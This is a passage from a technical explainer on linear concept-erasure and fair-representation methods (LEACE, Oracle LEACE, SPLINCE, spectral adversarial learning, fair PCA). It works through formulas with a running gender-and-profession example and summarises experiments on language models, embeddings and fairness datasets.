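Belrose and colleagues also used LEACE to study how much language models rely on grammar. They erased each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the input to every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They could not fit all the maps in advance, because erasing at one layer changes the features at all later layers. So they worked through the layers in order, fitting each map to features computed with the earlier maps already applied.

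They then measured how well the models predicted text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For the largest LLaMA model they tested, with 30 billion parameters, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 1.96. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.62, so the model uses part-of-speech information to predict text. SAL raised the loss to 3.16, which is worse than predicting from word frequencies alone (2.90).

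SAL removes the same directions as LEACE from any set of features, but it ignores the correlations between features, so it changes them more. Belrose and colleagues concluded that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the importance of grammar. An experiment with LEACE may overestimate it too. In Pythia 12B, another language model, LEACE raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20, which is also worse than the loss from predicting with word frequencies (2.66 for that model). This suggests that the erasure damaged more than grammar.

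The choice of method also affected the layer at which grammar seemed to matter most. Erasing the part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time did the most damage at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 without completely hiding the part of speech.

*Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) checks for side effects of this kind. It scrubs syntactic features from a translation model, confirms the removal with linear probes, and finds that the model's ability to translate single words from English to Japanese, which requires no syntax, declines only slightly.

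### Removing the source or language of a document

Search and clustering methods compare embeddings directly, without training a model that could adjust its weights to the changed embeddings, so the size of the change matters here too. Fan and colleagues tested LEACE on ten models that turn documents into embeddings.

One test used a pool of newspaper articles, executive orders and summaries of congressional bills. An algorithm sorted them into 21 clusters, the number of topics in the data. Before erasure, many clusters mostly contained documents from one source. The measure of success was purity, the share of documents that belong to the most common topic in their cluster. Erasing the source increased purity for every model and every combination of sources. With the GIST-small model, purity rose from 0.38 to 0.55 for bills and newspapers. The smallest gain was from 0.289 to 0.290, for E5-small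 on orders and newspapers.

In another test, each document had a counterpart about the same court case from a different source or in a different language, and a search succeeded if it ranked the counterpart first. For summaries of US Supreme Court cases from Wikipedia and the legal site Oyez, erasing the source raised E5-small's success rate from 0.40 to 0.75. Erasing the language helped most with Swiss court summaries in German and Italian, where the best result was the increase from 0.18 to 0.83 mentioned earlier. But MiniLM improved only from 0.003 to 0.023, because it is not a multilingual model and erasure cannot give it knowledge of a language.

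The gains from LEACE were largest when the embeddings varied mostly along a single direction. In the German and French summaries, this direction separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across the court and news datasets, the share of variance along this direction had a correlation of 0.79 with the gain.

One could delete that direction without using any labels. Fan and colleagues found that this worked about as well as LEACE for the E5 models on the Supreme Court summaries, but for other models it often helped little or even did harm. It also ruined the embeddings for other purposes. On an unrelated test of finding answers in consumer contracts, MiniLM's score fell from 0.66 to 0.02, whereas LEACE left it at 0.66.

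The benefits of LEACE depend on the data. When Fan and colleagues erased the source from English news articles, search did not improve, probably because there were dozens of sources and many had only a handful of articles. In 28 tasks of finding sentence translations, more than half of the scores changed by less than 0.01, and none fell by more than 0.01. Fan and colleagues also mention earlier work where removing the language with LEACE gave mixed results in multilingual search. If a document's topic is correlated with its source, erasing the source also distorts the information about the topic, just as removing gender affects profession.

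### Subtracting the regression on the attribute itself

LEACE subtracts the part of x that is proportional to the predicted attribute ẑ. Someone who knows the true z for every example can subtract the part proportional to z itself:

x′ = x − Σxz · (z − E[z]) / Var(z).

The method regresses x on z by least squares, then adds the average of x to the residual. EleutherAI, Belrose and Quirke's research group, calls it Oracle LEACE. The result is the closest to x of any features that have zero covariance with z, including features that are not linear functions of x.

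In the running example, Oracle LEACE moves every man by (−0.8, −0.4) and every woman by (0.8, 0.4), which removes the difference between the average man and the average woman.

| Map | Needs z for every person | R² for gender | R² for profession | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | No | 0 | 0.18 | 3.4 |
| LEACE | No | 0 | 0.18 | 2.5 |
| Oracle LEACE | Yes | 0 | 0.19 | 0.8 |

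The change is much smaller because the method uses each person's true gender instead of predicting it from the features. For a binary attribute, the change always equals the change under LEACE multiplied by the original R² for z, here 2.5 × 0.32. If the features already predict z almost perfectly, using the true z reduces the change only slightly.

The need for z is a serious restriction. To use the oracle version, a hospital would have to know whether the patient has a chest tube for every image it wants to share, while LEACE needs these labels only for the images used to fit the map. EleutherAI expects the oracle version to be more useful in interpretability research, where the labels are often available.

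EleutherAI also warns that Oracle LEACE can increase what nonlinear models can extract about z. Suppose x1 is always a whole number. After the shift, a man with x1 = 3 has 2.2, and a woman with x1 = 3 has 3.8. Every man is now 0.2 above a whole number and every woman 0.2 below one, so the new x1 reveals everyone's gender, however little the original x1 revealed about it. A neural network might use this pattern, although a linear model cannot. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information in this way, because it computes the new features from x alone.

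In preliminary experiments at EleutherAI, neural networks trained from scratch on data edited with Oracle LEACE often predicted the erased attribute better than networks trained on the original data. Quirke and Belrose call this "backfiring" and studied it in QLEACE, a related method that applies a different map to each class so that all classes have the same mean and covariance. They used QLEACE to erase the class of object shown, such as a ship, from standard datasets of small images.

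Two modern types of image network, Swin and ConvNeXt, learned slowly from the edited images at first. After about 16 passes through the data, their errors suddenly dropped, and they ended up with a lower loss than networks trained on unedited images. Quirke and Belrose also measured how hard the classes were to learn by adding up the loss over training sets of increasing size. For ConvNeXt on images with standardised pixel values, this measure fell from 5.09 to 1.67 with QLEACE but rose slightly, to 5.20, with ordinary LEACE.

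Because of this risk, EleutherAI recommends ordinary LEACE whenever someone will train a deep network on the edited features. It considers the oracle version most useful for editing features inside a trained, frozen network, which cannot learn the pattern.

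## SPLINCE: removing an attribute while fixing the covariance with the label

LEACE keeps the features as close as possible to the originals, but it ignores the label. In the running example it changes Σxy from (0.4, −0.1) to (0.3, −0.15), so the average surgeon and the average nurse end up closer together on x1 and further apart on x2. SPLINCE, the method of Holstege and colleagues, prevents this by adding a second condition to the first:

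PΣxz = 0 and PΣxy = Σxy.

Of all the linear maps that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the features the least, measured by mean squared change. An early version of the paper called it SPLICE. For a binary label, the second condition keeps the difference between the two label groups' average features unchanged.

### Fixing the wall as well as the rays

In the picture of a projection as a shadow on a wall, the first condition fixes the direction of the rays, and the second requires the wall to contain the arrow Σxy. With two features, this settles everything. Every new feature must be a multiple of x1 − 2x2, and every new point must lie on the line through (0.4, −0.1). The only such map that leaves Σxy unchanged is

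P = [[0.67, −1.33], [−0.17, 0.33]].

With more features, the two conditions leave some freedom, and SPLINCE uses it to change the features as little as possible. Let a = WΣxz and b = WΣxy be the two covariance vectors after whitening. Any direction perpendicular to both a and b can stay as it is, so the wall (the subspace SPLINCE projects onto) is spanned by b and all of those directions. SPLINCE therefore only changes the part of the whitened data that lies in the plane containing a and b.

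In that plane, let c be the part of a that is perpendicular to b:

c = a − b · (aᵀb / bᵀb).

For a binary attribute and a single label, the map is then

P = W⁻¹ (I − acᵀ / cᵀc) W.

This is the LEACE formula with c replacing one of the two a's in the numerator and both in the denominator. It sends a to zero because cᵀa = cᵀc, and it leaves b unchanged because cᵀb = 0. Among maps that do both, it makes the smallest change. In whitened coordinates, each row of P − I must have a fixed inner product with a and a zero inner product with b, and the shortest such vector is a multiple of c.

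The formula is easier to interpret in terms of predictions. Like LEACE, SPLINCE moves each person along Σxz, but the amount depends on r, the part of the predicted gender ẑ that is left after regressing it on ŷ, the best linear prediction of profession:

Px = x − Σxz · r / Var(r),

for features with mean zero. In the example, r = 0.06·x1 + 0.24·x2, with variance 0.072. The person at (4, 1) has r = 0.48 and so moves by 6.67 times (0.4, 0.2), to (1.33, −0.33). LEACE moved the same person to (1, −0.5). A person whose predicted gender is just what their predicted profession would suggest doesn't move at all.

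### When SPLINCE equals LEACE, and when it does not exist

The extra condition increases the mean squared change to the features. The change under SPLINCE is the change under LEACE divided by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two predictions ẑ and ŷ. This correlation is also the cosine of the angle between a and b. In the example, ρ² is 0.1, so the change rises from 2.5 to 2.5/0.9 = 2.78, which is still less than the 3.4 of mean projection.

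If ρ is zero, the whitened vectors are perpendicular, so LEACE already leaves Σxy unchanged and SPLINCE is the same map as LEACE.

SPLINCE does not exist if ρ is 1 or −1. Σxz and Σxy are then parallel, and no linear map can send a vector to zero while leaving a nonzero multiple of it unchanged. He and colleagues also require that the two covariances not be parallel. They will rarely be exactly parallel in real data, but the mean squared change rises steeply as they get closer to it. The change is about five times that of LEACE at ρ = 0.9 and about fifty times at ρ = 0.99.

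When the attribute or the label has several values, Σxz and Σxy have several columns, and a solution exists only if their column spaces share no nonzero vector. Each extra label makes this condition harder to satisfy. To preserve the covariances with all 28 professions in the biographies, SPLINCE would have to move people's representations using only the part of predicted gender that the predicted professions don't explain. It would have to move them further when that part is small.

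A weaker condition would preserve only the length of the vector Σxy, not the vector itself. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026), which treats LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of a broader framework, distinguishes the two conditions. The difference matters when the model is not refitted. A map could move every point onto the x2 axis and stretch the result until Σxy had its original length, but x1 would then be zero for every point, leaving no information for a model that reads only x1.

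### Why refitting cancels the difference

SPLINCE has the same kernel as LEACE and mean projection when z is binary. Holstege and colleagues proved that the three maps therefore give the same predictions after refitting without regularization.

The proof is short. Let P and Q be two projections with the same kernel. The difference between x and Qx lies in the kernel of Q, because Q(x − Qx) = Qx − Qx = 0. It therefore lies in the kernel of P too, so P(x − Qx) = 0, which means that

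PQx = Px.

Multiplying Qx by P gives Px, and multiplying Px by Q gives Qx. Linear models on either set of features can therefore make the same set of predictions, so minimising the same loss leads to the same fitted predictions. In the running example, the possible predictions are the multiples of x1 − 2x2, plus a constant.

The argument holds only if the loss has a single best set of predictions. Logistic regression has no such set when a linear boundary separates the training examples perfectly, which can happen when embeddings have more dimensions than there are examples. The weights then grow without limit during training, and the boundary converges to one that can depend on the projection's range.

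The kernel also determines how much linear information about y is lost. Before the edit, the R² for y is the squared length of b divided by Var(y). Afterwards, a linear model can use only scores whose whitened weights are perpendicular to a, so the part of b that lies along a is lost. That part has squared length (aᵀb)²/(aᵀa). Written with the original covariances, where Σzx is Σxz laid on its side as a row, the R² for y falls by

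(Σzx Σxx⁻¹ Σxy)² / (Σzx Σxx⁻¹ Σxz · Var(y)).

In the example, this is 0.02² / (0.08 × 0.25) = 0.02, so the R² falls from 0.20 to 0.18. The proportional loss is ρ², which is 10% here. SPLINCE loses exactly as much as LEACE because they have the same kernel.

R² can fall even when the covariance with the label is unchanged, because the edit can make features redundant. Before the edit, x1 alone had an R² of 0.16 for profession and x2 alone had 0.04. They were uncorrelated, so their combined R² was 0.20. After SPLINCE, each feature alone has an R² of 0.18, because its variance has fallen while its covariance with profession has stayed the same. But both features are now multiples of x1 − 2x2, so their combined R² is also 0.18.

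### Models with a penalty and models that nobody refits

The range still matters for models trained with a penalty on large weights and for frozen models, which are not refitted after the edit. The table compares the three maps on the running example. The penalised model minimises the mean squared error plus the sum of its squared weights. The frozen model is the best linear predictor of profession on the original features. The second column gives the length of PΣxy as a share of the length of Σxy.

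| Map | Label covariance kept | R², refitted without penalty | R², refitted with penalty | R², frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | 65% | 0.180 | 0.153 | 0.173 |
| LEACE | 81% | 0.180 | 0.165 | 0.180 |
| SPLINCE | 100% | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.178 |

SPLINCE performs best with the weight penalty. All three maps give the model the same score, x1 − 2x2, but SPLINCE represents it on a larger scale, so the model can use it with smaller weights and therefore a smaller penalty.

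SPLINCE doesn't always have this advantage, because LEACE is an oblique projection and can lengthen a vector as well as shorten it. If the covariances with profession were (0.2, −0.25) instead, LEACE would lengthen Σxy from 0.32 to 0.39. The same penalised model would then predict profession better after LEACE than after SPLINCE, which keeps the length at 0.32.

For the frozen model, SPLINCE keeps the difference between surgeons' and nurses' average scores at 0.2, whereas LEACE lowers it to 0.18. SPLINCE preserves this difference for any frozen linear model, which is the most direct benefit of the second condition. But the scores also become more spread out, with a variance of 0.056 instead of 0.050. For a model originally fitted by least squares, the extra spread always raises the squared error by at least as much as the larger difference lowers it, because LEACE already turns such a model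 into the one that refitting would produce.

After SPLINCE, the frozen least-squares model's squared error grows with ρ, and it exceeds that of a constant guess once ρ² is greater than one half. The model's scores may still rank people usefully, but they are far too extreme to serve as probabilities. SPLINCE is therefore riskiest for this kind of model when the attribute and the label are hardest to separate, which is also when it differs most from LEACE.

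### Gender within each profession

Keeping the label covariance also affects conditional leakage. The covariance between the new features and gender has two parts, one from differences between men and women in the same profession and one from men and women having different professions. The second part equals PΣxy · Cov(y, z) / Var(y), which is 0.4 times PΣxy in the example.

Linear guardedness requires the two parts to add up to zero. SPLINCE holds PΣxy at (0.4, −0.1), so the part from within professions must be −0.4 times that, or (−0.16, 0.04). He and colleagues conclude more generally that when the attribute and the label are correlated, SPLINCE always leaves some covariance with the attribute among examples that share a label.

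Before the edit, men scored on average 1.14 higher on x1 than women in the same profession. They score 0.76 lower after SPLINCE and 0.57 lower after LEACE. An attacker who knows people's professions and fits a linear model without a regularization penalty learns the same amount after either edit, because the two maps have the same kernel.

### Experiments on classifiers and language models

Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on the biographies and on a collection of toxic comments, varying how strongly the label was associated with the attribute. Because of this association, removing the attribute can also remove information about the label. They also measured how much of the label covariance each method preserved, although SPLINCE preserves all of it by design.

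SPLINCE outperformed the baselines on benchmarks including the biographies, removing the attribute with little damage to the main task. According to the paper's theorem, such an advantage over LEACE cannot come from extra linear information about the label when the attribute is binary. If the classifier is refitted, the advantage must come from the penalty or another aspect of the classifier's training.

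Language models are a more natural use for SPLINCE, because the layers that take the edited features as input usually stay frozen. Holstege and colleagues separated two kinds of gender information in Llama models. A model may link "nurse" with "she" because of a stereotype, and "mother" with "she" because of what the word means. An eraser that removes all gender information damages both links, whereas SPLINCE can treat the stereotype as z and the factual gender as y.

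They also used Winobias, a benchmark in which a model must work out which of two people, each identified by occupation, a pronoun refers to. A model that relies on stereotypes does worse on sentences where the answer goes against the stereotype about the occupation than on those where it fits. SPLINCE improved on the baselines here as well.

However, results were mixed across models, and the method sometimes failed when applied in middle layers. One likely reason is that many nonlinear steps follow a middle layer. Preserving the covariance gives a guarantee only for linear scores computed directly from the edited features, not for what later layers compute from them.

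Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that no theory yet explains when preserving this covariance helps. For penalised or frozen models, the user therefore has to compare SPLINCE with LEACE on held-out data.

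## Spectral adversarial learning: weighing label error against attribute leakage

LEACE and SPLINCE remove everything a linear model could use to predict the attribute. When the attribute and the label are closely related, this can also remove a lot of label information, and some users would rather accept a little leakage. *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning* (Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti, 2019) presents a method that lets the user choose how much leakage to accept.

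Adversarial representation learning uses three models. An encoder turns x into new features, a predictor uses these to predict y, and an adversary uses them to predict z. Researchers usually use neural networks for all three and train them against each other with small gradient steps. This training is often unstable and may never reach the best encoder. Sadeghi and colleagues instead made all three models linear, so they could compute the best encoder exactly. They call this method spectral adversarial representation learning (SARL).

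The encoder minimises

(1 − λ) × (the predictor's error) − λ × (the adversary's error),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Both errors are mean squared errors, and both the predictor and the adversary use the best possible weights for the encoder's output. At λ = 0 only the label matters, and at λ = 1 only hiding the attribute does.

### Turning the contest into an eigenvalue problem

Whitening again makes the errors easy to write down. As before, let a = WΣxz and b = WΣxy be the whitened covariances with the attribute and the label. Suppose the encoder outputs a single score, with whitened weights g of length one. The lowest possible errors are then

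- for the predictor: Var(y) − (bᵀg)²
- for the adversary: Var(z) − (aᵀg)²

The variances don't depend on the encoder, so it only has to minimise

λ(aᵀg)² − (1 − λ)(bᵀg)² = gᵀBg, where B = λaaᵀ − (1 − λ)bbᵀ.

The first term is the penalty for what the score reveals about z, and the second is the reward for what it reveals about y. A score is worth keeping if the total is negative. If the encoder outputs several scores with perpendicular whitened weights, the scores are uncorrelated and their totals add.

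The best scores come from the eigenvectors of B, the directions that B only multiplies by a number, called the eigenvalue. For an eigenvector g of length one, gᵀBg equals its eigenvalue. It is a standard result in linear algebra that the k perpendicular directions with the lowest total score are the eigenvectors with the k smallest eigenvalues. Only negative eigenvalues lower the total, so the encoder should keep every eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue and drop the others.

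In the running example, a = (0.2, 0.2) and b = (0.2, −0.1). With λ = 0.5,

B = [[0, 0.03], [0.03, 0.015]],

which has eigenvalues of about −0.023 and 0.038. The eigenvector for −0.023 is (0.79, −0.62). In the original coordinates, this score is a multiple of x1 − 1.56·x2. Its R² is 0.192 for profession and 0.005 for gender, compared with 0.20 and 0.32 before removal, and 0.18 and 0 after full removal.

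The encoder drops the other eigenvector because it would add only 0.008 to the R² for profession but 0.315 to the R² for gender.

### Why the solution also fixes the number of features

The number of output features equals the number of negative eigenvalues, whereas designers of neural encoders usually choose it by trial and error. Only the label part of B can make an eigenvalue negative, and for a label with k classes that part has at most k − 1 independent directions. The encoder therefore never needs more than k − 1 features.

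For a binary label, SARL produces one feature, however many there were originally. It would reduce a 768-dimensional embedding to a single number, whereas LEACE would leave 767 independent dimensions. SARL's output therefore gives nonlinear adversaries less information to exploit, but the recipient can only use it for the label the sender had in mind. This makes SARL a poor choice for a hospital that wants to share embeddings for many purposes.

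Directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero don't change the balance between label error and attribute leakage. Sadeghi and colleagues drop them too, because an extra feature might contain information that a stronger adversary could exploit.

### Why an awkward problem has an exact solution

Sadeghi and colleagues proved that the encoder's objective is neither convex nor differentiable, two properties that gradient methods usually rely on.

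The objective isn't convex. The score x1 − 1.56·x2 and its negative contain the same information, so they are equally good, but their average is zero for everyone, which is worse than either. With a convex objective, the average of two solutions can never be worse than both.

The objective is also discontinuous. Suppose the encoder outputs x1 − 1.56·x2 and a second feature, 0.001·x2. The adversary can multiply the second feature by 1,000, recover both original features and reach an R² of 0.32. Shrinking the factor from 0.001 to 0.000001 leaves the R² unchanged, but setting it to zero lowers the R² to 0.005. Gradients computed at nonzero factors do not reflect this drop.

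The exact solution avoids both difficulties because the errors depend only on which directions the encoder keeps, not on how it scales or mixes them. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore only had to consider perpendicular directions of length one. They solved the problem separately for each number of directions and picked the best result.

### The trade-off curve and its two ends

Varying λ gives the whole trade-off between predicting profession and hiding gender:

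| λ | Score that the encoder keeps | R² for profession | R² for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No encoder | x1 and x2 | 0.200 | 0.320 |
| 0 | x1 − x2 | 0.200 | 0.032 |
| 0.25 | x1 − 1.29·x2 | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| 0.5 | x1 − 1.56·x2 | 0.192 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | x1 − 1.80·x2 | 0.186 | 0.001 |
| Approaching 1 | x1 − 2·x2 | 0.180 | 0 |

The largest fall in leakage involves no loss in the R² for profession. At λ = 0 the objective gives gender no weight, but the R² for gender still falls from 0.32 to 0.032, because the encoder keeps only the best predictor of profession. Moving from there to λ = 0.5 lowers the R² for gender by another 0.027 and the R² for profession by 0.008. Removing the last 0.005 lowers the R² for profession by a further 0.012, which is the argument for stopping before leakage reaches zero.

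Sadeghi and colleagues derived formulas for both ends of the curve. For a binary attribute and a binary label, they are:

- The lowest possible label error, which the encoder reaches at λ = 0, is Var(y) − bᵀb.
- The highest adversary error that is possible without giving up any label accuracy is Var(z) − (aᵀb)² / (bᵀb).
- The highest possible adversary error is Var(z), the error of always guessing the average.
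- The lowest label error that is possible when the adversary can only guess is Var(y) − bᵀb + (aᵀb)² / (aᵀa).

In the example, these are 0.200, 0.242, 0.250 and 0.205. One can compute them before training anything to find out whether the features allow an acceptable compromise.

Full removal loses a share ρ² of the R² for the label, as SPLINCE does. Keeping only the best label predictor, at λ = 0, leaves the same share of the R² for the attribute, which is a tenth of the R² for gender in the example.

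If a and b are parallel, ρ² is 1 and no value of λ gives a compromise. The encoder keeps the one useful direction when λ is low and drops it when λ is high.

### Choosing λ

The same λ can weigh the two errors differently in different datasets, because the errors depend on how the variables are coded. Coding men as 2 instead of 1, with women still 0, multiplies the adversary's error by four, which gives it more weight. Whitening removes the dependence on scale for the features x, but not for y and z. Fair partial least squares uses raw covariances, so it still depends on the scale of x.

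It is therefore easier to choose a tolerable level of leakage and then search for the λ that produces it. The algorithm of Sadeghi and colleagues starts at λ = 0.5 and repeatedly halves the range. Suppose a user of the running example tolerates an R² of 0.01 for gender. The R² for gender is 0.005 at λ = 0.5, which is lower than necessary, and 0.014 at λ = 0.25, which is too high. The search settles near λ = 0.34, where the R² for profession is 0.196.

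Every λ gives the best encoder for some level of leakage, but some levels may have no λ that produces them, so a search over λ can miss an achievable compromise between label error and leakage. On Sadeghi and colleagues' training data, however, every level between the two bounds appeared reachable.

### Shapes and colours, faces and objects

The first test of SARL used artificial data, with four clusters of points in three dimensions. Each point's shape was the label and its colour was the attribute. At λ = 1, every method reduced the adversary's accuracy on colour to chance, 50%. A linear encoder trained by gradient steps matched SARL's linear encoder when λ was small, but gave worse compromises at larger values. Since both encoders were linear, the difference came from the training method.

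In a second test, the features came from photographs of 38 people, each lit from one of five directions. The label was the person's identity and the attribute was the direction of the light. From the raw data, an adversary identified the direction in 96% of cases, and a predictor identified the person in 78%. After linear SARL, the adversary's accuracy fell to 21% and the predictor's rose to 81%. Two neural methods identified people more accurately, at 89%, but an adversary using their features still identified the direction in 40% and 57% of cases.

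Lighting is unrelated to identity, so the two goals did not conflict. SARL also worked when the task was to hide identity and predict lighting. An adversary named the right person in 3% of cases, about chance for 38 people, and a predictor identified the lighting in 94%.

The third test was close to the opposite extreme, because the attribute determined the label. Sadeghi and colleagues used CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes that form 20 broader groups, with the class as the attribute and the group as the label. Fully removing the attribute would give all 100 classes, and therefore all 20 groups, the same average features. A linear predictor of the label would then have nothing to use, so only partial removal makes sense.

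SARL kept 19 features when λ was small, as expected for 20 groups. As λ grew, the number of features fell to one, and accuracy on the groups fell too. The nonlinear version of SARL did much better than the linear one and about as well as two neural methods. Those methods could adapt the whole image network, whereas SARL only edited 64 features from a pretrained network.

### Income and credit

The most familiar results are for two standard fairness datasets, Adult and German credit. In Adult, the label is income and the attribute is gender. In German credit, the label is whether someone is a good credit risk and the attribute is age, split into two groups. After fitting the encoder, Sadeghi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict the label and a small neural network to predict the attribute. The neural network was a stronger adversary than the linear one the encoder was designed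 to resist.

The table shows accuracies in per cent. ML-ARL and MaxEnt-ARL are the two neural methods from the face test. The last row for income and credit uses the class ratios in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021).

| | Income | Gender | Credit | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 85.0 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| ML-ARL | 84.4 | 67.7 | 74.4 | 80.2 |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 84.6 | 65.5 | 72.5 | 80.0 |
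| SARL | 84.1 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 80.9 |
| Always guessing the larger group | 75.2 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 81.0 |

With SARL, the adversary was only as accurate as guessing "man" every time, and accuracy in predicting income fell by less than one percentage point. On the German credit dataset, label accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

These losses look different when compared with the gain over guessing (last row). On Adult, the raw features beat guessing by 9.8 points and SARL beat it by 8.9, a loss of about a tenth. On German credit, the margin fell from 10 points to 6.3, a loss of more than a third. But German credit has only 1,000 people, so part of that difference may be noise.

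Sadeghi and colleagues concluded that SARL outperformed all the neural methods. On German credit, it had the highest label accuracy. On Adult, ML-ARL and MaxEnt-ARL both predicted income slightly better, and SARL came first only in how close the adversary's accuracy was to guessing. By that measure MaxEnt-ARL had 1.9 points of leakage, because its adversary did worse than guessing and a gap in either direction counts.

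The encoder for Adult gave almost no weight to the gender column. This is only weak evidence that the encoding removes gender information, because the other columns also predict gender. The adversary's 85.0% accuracy on the raw data presumably comes from features without the gender column, since an adversary that had it would always be right.

### Why matching the majority rate is weak evidence

About 67% of the people in the Adult dataset are men. An adversary can beat the accuracy of always guessing "man" only if it finds people who are more likely to be women than men. A feature can contain a lot of information about gender without identifying any such people.

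Income itself is an example. Since 31% of men and 11% of women in Adult are high earners, about 85% of the high earners and 61% of the low earners are men. The best guess of a person's gender is therefore "man" in both income groups, and it is right about 67% of the time. By the test in the table, income reveals nothing about gender, even though learning that someone is a high earner raises the probability that they are a man from 67% to 85%.

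AUROC detects this because it measures how well a score ranks men above women, regardless of the proportion of men. Income has an AUROC of 0.60, which is above chance. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies among men and among women, also detects it. Always guessing "man" scores 50%, while guessing "man" only for high earners scores 60%.

The face test doesn't have this weakness, because its five lighting directions were about equally common. An adversary that learned anything useful about the direction would usually have scored above 20% accuracy.

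Other researchers have moved away from plain accuracy for this reason. *Dikaios* (2022), which audits models by trying to infer people's attributes, uses balanced accuracy and calls plain accuracy misleading when groups differ greatly in size. *Why2Speak* (2026) makes AUROC its main measure of what a model's internal features reveal.

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026), training a nonlinear encoder on Adult to make its output independent of the attribute lowered the AUROC for predicting the attribute from 0.93 to between 0.56 and 0.58, depending on the adversary, which is still above chance. Among people with the same label, the AUROC was still as high as 0.85, so most of the remaining leakage was conditional on the label.

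The small loss on Adult would be unsurprising if income and gender were only weakly correlated. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti (2021), in *Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers*, put this correlation at 0.03 and inferred that one can remove gender completely with negligible loss. But the shares of high earners above imply a correlation of about 0.22. The loss could still be small, because it depends on the correlation between the best predictions of income and gender from the features, not on the correlation between income and gender.

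### Nonlinear encoders and later work

Sadeghi and colleagues also derived a kernel version of SARL, in which the encoder can be nonlinear. The encoder describes each person by their similarity to every person in the training data, then applies a linear map to these similarities. The predictor and the adversary remain linear, so the solution still comes from the negative eigenvalues of a matrix. The matrix now has a row for each training example instead of each feature, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

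The kernel encoder did much better than the linear encoder on the artificial clusters, where it hid colour completely and still predicted shape better. On Adult and German credit, the two encoders had exactly the same accuracies.

The Michigan group that developed SARL has since relaxed the method's assumptions one at a time. Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti replaced the encoder with a deep network that can work directly on images, and kept exact formulas for the predictor and the adversary. Only the encoder still needs gradient steps, so networks no longer train against each other. They tested the method on celebrity photographs, with high cheekbones as the label and smiling as the attribute, two traits with a correlation of 0.45. It gave better and more stable trade-offs than ordinary adversarial training.

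Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, addressed leakage that adversaries can miss when they minimise squared error. Suppose the feature is cos(u) and the attribute is sin(u), where u is an angle that is equally likely to be positive or negative. The feature determines the size of the attribute but not its sign, so the guess with the lowest squared error is always zero and the adversary detects no leakage.

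The new method measures the covariance of the encoder's output with many functions of the attribute, such as its square, and again reduces to an eigenvalue problem. In an artificial test built on this example, SARL did not make its output independent of the attribute at any λ. On the celebrity photographs, where both the label and the attribute were categories, SARL did as well as the new method. The size of a binary attribute cannot vary separately from its average, so this extension matters mainly for attributes such as age in years.

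On one dataset, employment records from New York, spectral adversarial learning didn't cover the whole trade-off curve between label error and attribute leakage. The paper suggests that the λ-weighted objective may be the cause, since it can miss some of the best trade-offs.

*Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them* (Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti, 2024) extended the approach to equalized odds by measuring dependence on the attribute only among people with the same label. It also distinguished the best trade-off that any method could achieve, given how the label and the attribute are related, from the best achievable with the available features. The gap between these two limits shows how much could be gained from better data. Most of the more than 1,000 pretrained models compared with these limits were far from the best trade-off.

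In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, the group's latest method, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) replace the exact solution with many small changes to the features, to protect the attribute from nonlinear adversaries. They measure accuracy on the label and the attribute after each step, which traces a trade-off curve without varying λ. On the biographies, using embeddings from a DeepSeek language model, they reduced accuracy on gender to about the majority rate with only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. This test is more informative than the one on Adult because only about 53% of the people in the biographies belong to the majority gender.

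## Fair PCA and fair partial least squares: keeping only a few components

For a binary label, the spectral method reduces any number of features to one. Fair principal component analysis and fair partial least squares also reduce the number of features, but let the user choose how many to keep.

Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors of Σxx with the largest eigenvalues, and projecting onto the first k of them changes the data less than projecting onto any other k directions.

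### PCA without the direction of the attribute

Kleindessner and colleagues look for the k-dimensional projection that changes the data least among those whose new features all have zero covariance with z. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute Σxz.
2. Find perpendicular directions of length one that together span everything perpendicular to Σxz. Put them in the columns of a matrix R.
3. Compute the k eigenvectors of RᵀΣxxR with the largest eigenvalues, and put them in the columns of a matrix Λ.
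4. Set U = RΛ. A person's new features are Uᵀx.

A score w·x has covariance w·Σxz with the attribute z, so step 2 leaves only scores that linearly guard z. Step 3 is ordinary PCA on what remains, and the whole procedure takes about as long as PCA alone.

In the running example, ordinary PCA with k = 1 keeps x1, which has 80% of the total variance and an R² of 0.16 for both gender and profession. The only direction available to fair PCA is (1, −2). Its score, (x1 − 2x2)/√5, has 32% of the variance, an R² of 0 for gender and an R² of 0.18 for profession.

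If k is one less than the number of features, fair PCA drops only the direction Σxz and so keeps the same information as mean projection. The two methods differ when k is smaller.

For an attribute with m groups, the algorithm uses m yes-or-no variables, one for membership of each group, and removes the covariance with all of them. This eliminates at most m − 1 directions. To hide several attributes at once, the algorithm uses all their variables together. Hiding gender (two groups) and race (five groups) would eliminate at most 1 + 4 = 5 directions. Men and women would then have the same average features, and so would the five racial groups, but the averages for Black women and white women might still differ. Treating each of the ten combinations as its own group would prevent that, but would eliminate up to nine directions.

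*Fair CCA for Fair Representation Learning* (2025) applies the same step to two sets of measurements of the same people. It removes from each set the direction of that set's covariance with z, then looks for pairs of scores, one from each set, with the highest possible correlation.

### Partial removal that depends on the recipient

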